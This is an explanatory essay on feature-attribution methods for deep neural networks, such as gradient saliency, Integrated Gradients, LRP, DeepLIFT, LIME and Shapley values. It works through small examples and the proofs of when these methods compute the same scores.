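# Why new explanation methods for deep learning are often small variations on old ones, and how to test whether one is new

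## What do explanation methods for deep networks compute?

Deep neural networks are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set from examples during training. Reading the parameters gives a person little idea why a particular input led to a particular output. Explanation methods are attempts to find the reason. Among the most common are attribution methods, which score each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) for its contribution to one prediction. When the input is a photograph, the scores can be drawn over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the past decade or so. Many are closely related, and comparing their basic calculations makes the similarities easier to see.

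### The function, the input and the scores

An image classifier is a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "dog", "cat" and "spoon". Its input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, with three numbers for each pixel of a colour photograph, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. The network computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and its output label is the class with the highest score. Explaining why the label is "dog" means explaining the single function $S_{\text{dog}}$, or $f$ for short. An attribution method takes $f$ and $x$ and returns an attribution vector $\phi(f,x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, with one number for each entry of the input. In most methods, a positive $\phi_i$ means that $x_i$ counts in favour of "dog", and a negative one means that it counts against.

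The standard explanation of a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$ is that input $i$ adds $w_ix_i$ to the score. A deep network is not linear, so how much one pixel matters depends on the values of the others.

A network with two inputs can show the problem. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the dog's left ear is visible and 0 if not, let $x_2$ do the same for the right ear, and let $f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$, so that either ear alone gives the full score. The network computes this function with one hidden unit, $h = \max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$, and outputs $1-h$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this shape to show where popular methods fail. The photograph shows both ears, so $x = (1,1)$ and $f(x) = 1$, and we want to know how much each ear contributed to that score.

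### Slopes at the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the simplest method, gradient saliency, to deep image classifiers. Very close to $x$ a smooth function looks linear, so they replaced $f$ with its first-order Taylor expansion around the photograph and read off the slopes:

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

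Pixel $i$ gets a large score if a tiny change to it would change the dog score a lot. Back-propagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all $d$ slopes in one backward pass, so the method takes very little computation. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of each pixel's three magnitudes. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had already applied a similar technique in Bayesian classification.

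Gradient saliency can mislead because it uses the slope at a single point. In the example with the ears, $f$ is flat around $(1,1)$, so both slopes are 0 and gradient saliency gives neither ear any credit, even though the score depends only on the ears. This is usually called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with one input, where $f(x) = 1-e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034.

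Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input itself:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $w_ix_i$ when the model is linear. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The maps tend to look sharper, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph and not from the network. The paper adds that if the image format stores black as 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even for a network that classifies the ball correctly. The method also doesn't fix saturation. For the ears, the input is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the product is still 0.

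Smilkov and colleagues were after a different defect, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. They moved a photograph along a step too small for a person to notice and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel. The derivatives swung widely while the network's label stayed correct throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

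They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. In the ears example, noise in that range almost never reaches the sloping part of $f$, so both ears score practically 0. The scores depend partly on the width of the noise, rising to about 0.08 for each ear at $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 0.24 at $\sigma = 1$.

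### Comparing the input with an absence

Occlusion dispenses with slopes. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of an image and recorded what happened to the classifier's output. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with a grey square over patch $p$, the score of the patch is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

The method requires running the network again for each patch, but it needs no access to the network's internals. It still gives 0 to each ear, because when either ear is removed, the other keeps the score at 1. Removing patches one at a time cannot reveal a feature's effect if another feature is enough to keep the score unchanged.

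Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, went back to gradients but collected them along a route. Choose a reference input $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing here", such as a black image. Move in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, add up the slopes on the way, and multiply by the distance each input has travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

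This is Integrated Gradients. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the ears, with $x' = (0,0)$, the route is $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The slope with respect to each ear is 1 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so each ear gets a score of 1/2.

### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer. The output starts with relevance $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in:

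$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to $j$. A neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs put in 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. *What is relevant in a text document?*, an application of LRP to text, states the principle behind the rule: the relevances in every layer sum to the class score. A common variant, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by numbers near zero.

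Biases, the constant terms inside the network, make it harder to divide the output among the inputs. In the small network, the hidden unit $h$ is 0 when both ears are visible, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant in $1-h$. Because the hidden unit contributes nothing, the epsilon rule passes no relevance back through it. Both ears get 0, and all the relevance stays with the bias.

DeepLIFT also works backwards, but on differences. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network twice, on the actual input and on a reference input, and note how far each neuron's activation moves between the two runs. Contributions must sum to the movement of the output:

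$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta y} = \Delta y,\qquad \Delta y = f(x)-f(x')$$

DeepLIFT defines a multiplier for each connection, the input's contribution divided by the change in the input, and combines multipliers across layers as the chain rule combines derivatives. At a nonlinearity with a single input, its Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the slope over a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. In the ears example, with no ears as the reference, the hidden unit's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore $(-1)/(-2) = 1/2$, whereas the derivative at $(1,1)$ is 0. Each ear again gets 1/2.

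Choosing a reference requires some knowledge of the data. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero image for handwritten digits on a black background. For DNA, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the original sequence.

### Removing many combinations

LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. For a photograph, the procedure divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random subsets of them, and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the class score from which patches were present:

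$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_iz_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is present and 0 if not, $x_z$ is the altered image, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complicated models. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the explanation.

With two ears there are four combinations, with scores 1 (both), 1 (left only), 1 (right only) and 0 (neither). If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit gives each ear 1/2, with a constant of 1/4. If instead every missing ear halves the weight of a combination, each ear gets 1/3. In the first fit, the constant and the two ear values add up to a prediction of 5/4 for the original photograph, whose true score is 1.

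Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. Whichever ear arrives first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the average is 1/2 for each. The sum has a term for every subset, which puts exact calculation out of reach for anything like a photograph.

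The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be "present". In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, and called the resulting scores SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The scores then add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average prediction, which is the expected output when no feature is known. Because the expectation is hard to compute, they approximated it, for instance by assuming that the features are independent. Their KernelSHAP method estimates the scores with a weighted regression.

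Class activation maps are another large family of explanation methods, used for convolutional image networks. They compute a weighted sum of a layer's feature maps, using weights for the chosen class, and resize the result to cover the input image.

| Method | Calculation | Score for each ear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | slope at the input | 0 |
| Gradient times input | slope times input value | 0 |
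| SmoothGrad | average slope over noisy copies | about 0, 0.08 or 0.24, depending on the noise |
| Occlusion | drop in score after one removal | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | slopes added up from a reference input | 1/2 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | score passed back in proportion to input | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | differences from a reference run, passed back | 1/2 |
| LIME | linear fit to many removals | 1/2 or 1/3, depending on the weights |
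| Shapley value | average contribution over all orders | 1/2 |

### Three meanings of "baseline"

Several of these calculations depend on what counts as absence, and the terminology for it is inconsistent. The literature uses the word "baseline" in three senses, and Sarpong and Commey use all three.

Its first meaning is the reference input $x'$ of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The choice of $x'$ is part of the question that the attribution answers. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$ from the reference $(0,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$ from the reference $(1,0)$. Both attributions are correct, since the second explains only the effect of changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1. The grey square in occlusion also acts as a reference, because it is part of how the method defines absence.

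"Baseline" can also mean the fill value used in testing an explanation method. To compute a deletion score, for example, researchers replace pixels in order of attributed importance and track the model's output. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) calls the replacement the baseline state and says it is usually a constant such as zero but can be random noise. A paper can therefore use "baseline" for both a black reference input in the method and a black fill value in the test, even though the two are chosen separately.

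A baseline can also be a comparison method, an existing or deliberately trivial method that a new one must beat. Smilkov and colleagues use "baseline methods" in this sense for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. The terms "reference input", "fill value" and "comparison method" distinguish the three senses of "baseline".

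### Why there is no answer key

Attributions for a real network have no ground truth to check them against, whereas a classifier's prediction for a photograph can be checked against its label. Anyone with the parameters can recompute every step of $f$, but $f$ only determines the output for each input. Someone still has to define how much credit each input feature gets for that output. In the product $x_1x_2$, for example, setting either factor to zero removes the whole score, so the function determines the total credit but not how to split it. A deep network has interactions like this among thousands of features.

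Mistakes are also hard to trace. Suppose a saliency map for "dog" highlights the lawn. The network may rely on lawns, which often surround dogs in photographs, or the method may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished these two possibilities from each other and from a third, the odd behaviour of networks on artificially altered images. They therefore turned to axioms, properties that a method should have whatever the network. Axioms rule out some methods, but researchers still have to decide which axioms to require.

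The same uncertainty applies to the speckles that SmoothGrad removes. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that these pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case a noisy map would be the accurate one. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye. On a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, where "coherent" meant that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background.

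An explanation's plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model actually computes. The two differ when a network reaches its answer in a way people don't expect. Fel gives the example of a network that identifies cats by the grass around them. A faithful map would highlight the grass, but a test that rewards highlights on the cat would score it poorly. The same test would pass a map with a crisp outline of the cat, even though that map would hide the network's reliance on grass, which its users need to know about.

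The opposite failure occurs in practice. Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps in the SmoothGrad comparison. Adebayo and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey summarise, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values and found that guided backpropagation still produced visually similar maps. Random weights contain nothing learned from training, so a map that stays similar after the replacement gets its clear appearance mostly from edges in the photograph.

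### Many methods and no agreed way to sort them

Explanation methods were designed for different purposes, such as approximating the network linearly, removing speckles, conserving relevance or dividing credit fairly among players. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that the motivations look distinct while the techniques recur, and they sort the field into perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Methods with different motivations can compute the same thing, but agreement on one example doesn't show that they do. In the ear example, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give each ear 1/2. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with the input $(1,3)$ and the reference $(0,0)$, the first two give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan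 and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that it was often unclear how explanation methods were related and when to prefer one over another. Researchers have since published many more, but they still have no agreed way to show that a new formula differs from the old ones in more than notation, or that a cleaner heatmap is closer to what the network computes.

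## Which attribution methods turn out to be the same calculation?

In the example with the ears, LRP and gradient times input both gave each ear 0, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both gave each ear 1/2. These matches are expected, because researchers have proved that certain pairs of attribution methods return the same scores for every input when the network and settings meet stated conditions. Real networks often don't meet those conditions. A single artificial neuron is enough to show where the methods agree and where they differ.

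### Six methods on one neuron

Most image networks apply the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, at each neuron. One such neuron, with two inputs, is $f(a,b)=\text{ReLU}(2a+b)$. The input is $(1,1)$, where the score is 3, and the reference input is $(0,0)$.

The slopes at $(1,1)$ are 2 and 1, so gradient times input gives $(2,1)$. LRP divides the score of 3 in proportion to the contributions 2 and 1, which also gives $(2,1)$. The slopes are constant between the reference and the input, so Integrated Gradients gives the same result. For DeepLIFT, the sum inside the neuron and the neuron's output both rise from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are again $(2,1)$. Removing $a$ lowers the score by 2 and removing $b$ lowers it by 1, whether or not the other input is present, so occlusion and Shapley values also give $(2,1)$.

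All six methods agree because $2a+b$ never falls below 0 in this range, so the ReLU has no effect and $f$ is linear. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that five of the methods (gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and occlusion) all return $w_ix_i$ on a linear model with a zero reference.

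Adding a bias of −1 gives $f(a,b)=\text{ReLU}(2a+b-1)$. The score is 2 with both inputs present, 1 with only $a$, and 0 with only $b$ or with neither.

Gradient times input still gives $(2,1)$, because the bias doesn't change the slopes at $(1,1)$. These scores add up to 3, although the neuron's output is 2. LRP gives the inputs the same scores if the bias counts as a contributor, because the contributions 2, 1 and −1 add up to the output. The −1 is then assigned to the bias. If the bias is left out of the denominator, the output is split between the two inputs as 4/3 and 2/3. Occlusion also gives $(2,1)$, since removing $a$ lowers the output from 2 to 0 and removing $b$ lowers it from 2 to 1. Neither removal takes the sum inside the neuron below 0, so the flat part of the ReLU has no effect.

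Integrated Gradients follows the route $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The neuron is off until $\alpha=1/3$, so the slopes of 2 and 1 apply for only two thirds of the route, and the scores are $(4/3,\,2/3)$. DeepLIFT gets the same fraction from the two endpoints by dividing the rise in the neuron's output, which is 2, by the rise in the sum inside the neuron, which is 3 (from −1 to 2).

Shapley values give $(3/2,\,1/2)$. If $a$ arrives first, it adds 1 and $b$ then adds 1. If $b$ arrives first, it adds nothing and $a$ then adds 2. Input $a$ gets a larger share than under Integrated Gradients because only $a$ can pass the threshold alone.

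A negative weight can also make the methods give different scores, even without a bias. For $\text{ReLU}(2a-b)$ with $a=b=1$, removing $a$ changes the sum from 1 to −1, but the output only falls from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives $a$ a score of 1, while the gradient methods give it 2.

| Method | ReLU(2a + b) | ReLU(2a + b − 1) | ReLU(2a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
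| LRP, bias in the denominator | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Occlusion | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (2, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) | (2, −1) |
| Shapley value | (2, 1) | (3/2, 1/2) | (3/2, −1/2) |

### LRP and gradient times input

The first two rows of the table match in every column, and would on a much larger network too. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that basic LRP equals gradient times input if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max-pooling (which passes on the largest of several values). The denominators must include each bias, treated as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. For the epsilon rule, the small constant $\varepsilon$ must also be negligible. Shrikumar and colleagues published a similar proof the same year,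 in their first paper on DeepLIFT.

The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that every neuron $j$ in some layer has relevance $R_j=a_j\,\partial S/\partial a_j$, its activation times the slope of the class score. This is true of the output itself, where the slope is 1. For an active ReLU neuron, the denominator in the LRP rule is the neuron's own activation $a_j$, so for the layer below

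$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_j\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}=a_i\sum_jw_{ij}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}=a_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}$$

where the sum runs over the active neurons. The activations cancel, and the last step is the ordinary chain rule. Inactive neurons pass back nothing under either method. Repeating the step down to the input leaves $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$.

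LRP therefore has the same weaknesses as gradient times input. Kindermans and colleagues added increasing noise to handwritten digits and compared the LRP maps with plain gradient maps. The LRP maps were crisp on clean digits, partly because the black background has the value 0 and so must score 0. They got worse as the noise grew, while the gradient maps stayed fairly stable.

Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other nonlinearities. If $g$ is the nonlinearity and $z$ its input, the epsilon rule amounts to gradient times input with the slope $g'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$ throughout the backward pass. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which is still sensible. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at 0, so its ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0. At $z=0.01$, the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. In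 their tests, the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores on sigmoid networks.

Other LRP rules differ from gradient times input by an adjustable amount. The gamma rule, from *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), replaces each weight $w$ with $w+\gamma w^+$, where $w^+$ is $w$ if positive and 0 otherwise. At $\gamma=0$ it is gradient times input. For the neuron with the bias, $\gamma=1$ gives $(1.6,\,0.8)$, and the scores approach $(4/3,\,2/3)$ as $\gamma$ grows. The paper reports that a larger $\gamma$ brings the scores closer to Shapley values in practice, and it does so in this example too.

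Later papers tend to change the conditions when they repeat these results. Sarpong and Commey state the match between the epsilon rule and gradient times input only for networks without biases, which is narrower than the original proofs. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient times input without giving any conditions, which is too broad because the neuron with a bias of −1 is a counterexample.

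### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT fits the same pattern. Ancona and colleagues showed that its scores are $x-x'$ times a gradient in which the Rescale multiplier replaces each slope $g'(z)$:

$$\frac{g(z)-g(z')}{z-z'}$$

Here $z'$ is the neuron's input during the reference run. When the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and $g(0)=0$, every neuron is at 0 in the reference run and the ratio becomes $g(z)/z$, so DeepLIFT is the same as LRP. If the nonlinearities are also ReLUs, Integrated Gradients also gives the same result, because scaling the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number scales the output by the same number, so the slopes are constant along the path from zero to the input.

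DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients still agree when a network has biases, provided it has one layer of nonlinearities and a linear output. Each neuron's input moves at a constant rate from $z'$ to $z$ along a straight route, so the neuron's average slope equals the ratio above. This is why the two methods matched for the ears.

A second layer can break the match. Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes in successive layers, whereas DeepLIFT averages each slope separately and multiplies the averages. Consider

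$$f(a,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(a-1)+b-1\big)$$

at $(2,2)$ with reference $(0,0)$, where the score is 2. Both neurons switch on halfway along the route, and from then on each input has slope 1, so Integrated Gradients gives $(1,1)$. In DeepLIFT, the inner neuron has a multiplier of 1/2 and the outer one a multiplier of 2/3. Input $a$ passes through both and gets $2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=2/3$, and $b$ passes through only the outer one and gets 4/3. Both pairs add up to 2, so a check of completeness would not reveal the difference.

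Sundararajan and colleagues had identified the cause, which is that the chain rule does not hold in general for finite steps. They objected that DeepLIFT and LRP can therefore give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The objection does not apply to LRP under the conditions of the Kindermans proof, because LRP is then equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the function.

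The two methods differ more when a network multiplies activations together, as the gates of an LSTM (a type of network for sequences) do. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, which equals 1 at $(2,1)$. Integrated Gradients from zero gives $(3/4,\,1/4)$. Their formulation of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slopes for the product and gives $(1,1)$, which adds up to twice the function's value. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper has a separate rule for products that splits the interaction equally. That rule would give $(1/2,\,1/2)$, which adds up to the correct total but still differs from Integrated Gradients.

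### KernelSHAP and Shapley values

KernelSHAP is LIME's linear fit with weights chosen so that it returns Shapley values. With $v(S)$ defined as for Shapley values, it solves

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_S\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model must match $v$ exactly at both. Software can use a large constant such as a million instead, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a package for computing Shapley values. The paper credits the least-squares form to Charnes and colleagues in 1988 as well as to Lundberg and Lee, so KernelSHAP's central equation is almost thirty years older than the method.

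At the best fit, the difference $\phi_i-\phi_j$ between the scores of any two features $i$ and $j$ is a weighted average of $v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})$ over all sets $T$ that contain neither feature, with weights proportional to $|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!$. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same average. Both methods also fix the total at $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so the fit must give the Shapley values. For the neuron with the bias, the difference is $1-0=1$ and the total is 2, so the scores are 3/2 and 1/2.

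The equality holds when the regression includes every subset, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes. When the regression includes only a sample of subsets, KernelSHAP gives an estimate whose error depends on the sample. A photograph divided into 50 patches has about $10^{15}$ subsets, so in practice KernelSHAP nearly always uses a sample. The equality also requires both calculations to use the same $v$.

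LIME's usual weights do not give Shapley values. If each missing input halves the weight, the fit for the same neuron gives $(5/3,\,2/3)$. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's standard exponential ones and found that the choice of weights significantly changed how the fit divided nonlinear effects among features.

### SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME

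SmoothGrad averages slopes, and LIME needs only the model's outputs, so they look like very different methods. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have the same expected scores. The variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to continuous inputs and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. If both methods draw noisy inputs $\tilde x$ from the same distribution $\mathcal N(x,\Sigma)$, then

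$$\mathbb E[\nabla f(\tilde x)]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{cov}\big(\tilde x,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The left side is SmoothGrad, and the right side is the standard formula for the slopes of a linear regression, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. The two sides are equal by Stein's lemma, a property of the Gaussian distribution. With noise of standard deviation 1, the neuron with the bias is on for about 81 per cent of the noisy copies, so both methods approach $(1.63,\,0.81)$.

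LIME as people normally use it differs from C-LIME in several ways. It uses distance weights and a complexity penalty, which C-LIME drops. It also usually converts continuous features into discrete categories, and it hides patches of a photograph where C-LIME would add noise. For the ears, C-LIME with noise of 0.5 would give 0.08, the same as SmoothGrad, while LIME gives 1/2 or 1/3. Some departures from C-LIME matter less. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared coefficients changes $\Sigma^{-1}$ to $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$. When the noise is equal and independent in every input, this shrinks all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

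SmoothGrad and C-LIME have equal expected scores but can need different numbers of samples. The paper's bounds on the number needed grow with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d\ln d$ for C-LIME. On small networks trained on simulated, company bankruptcy and online shopping data, with at most 15 features, the two sets of scores nearly coincided after about 100 samples. For a photograph, a regression with 150,528 unknown slopes needs more than 150,528 samples to have a unique solution, while SmoothGrad users typically stop at about 50.

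### Different maps that lose sight of the prediction

A method can also produce maps that are very different from the plain gradient's, and worse as a result. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, an earlier method from Zeiler and Fergus, differ from the plain gradient only in how the backward signal passes through each ReLU. The plain gradient blocks the signal wherever the neuron was off during the forward pass. Deconvolution blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, and guided backpropagation blocks it if either condition holds.

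*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains that these maps look clean because they approximately reproduce the input image. It analyses a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random weights, and proves that with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained. Each filter covers a small patch of the image, and only filters that responded to the patch pass anything back. Random filters that respond to a patch resemble it slightly, so averaging many of them approximately recovers the patch. The plain gradient combines the same filters with positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the filters with negative weights, so the image remains visible. Deconvolution needs max-pooling to get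 a similar effect.

Training makes the recovery partial, because filters that have learned to detect edges ignore patches without edges. The guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps still depend little on the class. Nie and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the image classifier VGG-16 to compare maps for two randomly chosen classes per photograph. The gradient maps differed far more than those of the other two methods. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the other two hardly changed.

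Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related failure in LRP rules that pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends towards rank 1, meaning that it sends every vector in the same direction. Suppose every layer splits relevance between two neurons using the matrix

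$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Starting with all the relevance on the "cat" neuron gives $(0.6,\,0.4)$ after one layer and $(0.50016,\,0.49984)$ after five. Starting on "dog" gives the same numbers in reverse. After five layers, the two explanations are practically identical, even though the last layer determines which animal the network predicts.

Sixt and colleagues sent random relevance vectors backwards through VGG-16 and another large classifier, ResNet-50, and measured how closely the vectors aligned. For nearly all the modified rules they tested, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and PatternAttribution, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Basic LRP did not produce this alignment, because it is gradient times input. Neither did DeepLIFT, which Sixt and colleagues attribute to positive and negative relevance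 affecting each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's vectors aligned too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. Weight-randomisation tests showed the same division between methods.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that such theories describe known behaviour but can't predict anything new. It proposes that these maps show the input information the network used rather than a score for each input. If so, the maps may still be useful, but not for attribution.

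### How far apart the methods are on real networks

A proof that two methods are equal applies only to networks that meet its conditions, and it doesn't show how much the methods differ on other networks. Ancona and colleagues compared the methods in practice with a test they called Sensitivity-n. They set $n$ randomly chosen features to zero and checked whether the resulting drop in the class score matched the sum of those features' attributions. For each $n$, they computed the correlation between the two across 100 random sets per input, then averaged it over about a thousand inputs per dataset.

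DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients produced very similar results on most of the image networks, and the authors recommend DeepLIFT there as a faster approximation. The two methods diverged on the LSTM, as expected from the problem with products. Occlusion did best when $n$ was small and worse as it grew. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, every method gave practically the same result. The authors proved that no method in the comparison can pass the test for every $n$ unless the model is effectively linear. The film-review network was nearly linear, since each word contributed regardless of its context. Methods can therefore agree because the network is simple, and such agreement is little evidence that they are the same calculation.

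Larger comparisons have found much less agreement. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order.

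## Are the many methods just different settings of a few choices?

The low correlations that Krishna and colleagues found show that the popular methods do not all perform the same calculation. The methods could still follow one general procedure and differ only in a few choices, such as the reference input. Researchers have tried to define such a procedure at least eight times since 2017. Every version omits some well-known methods, and the broadest versions treat methods as alike even when their scores differ.

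### Removing features

Lundberg and Lee started from the linear formula that LIME fits, $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_iz_i$. They called any explanation of this form an additive feature attribution and showed that six existing methods fit it, including LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT. The form excludes very little, because any list of scores can serve as the $\phi_i$. Their main theorem adds three conditions. The scores and the constant must add up to the model's output. A feature that already has its reference value must score 0. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, the feature's score must not fall. For a given $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, only Shapley values meet all three. LIME fails the first condition in the ears example, where its fit predicted 5/4 but the model's output was 1. Sarpong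 and Commey point out that the theorem also leaves the choice of $v$ open.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes methods by how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion removes one feature at a time by replacing pixels with a constant, and measures the class score. PredDiff differs only in drawing the replacement from values that are likely given the rest of the input. The permutation test, an old tool for tabular data, shuffles one column at a time and measures the model's error over a whole dataset.

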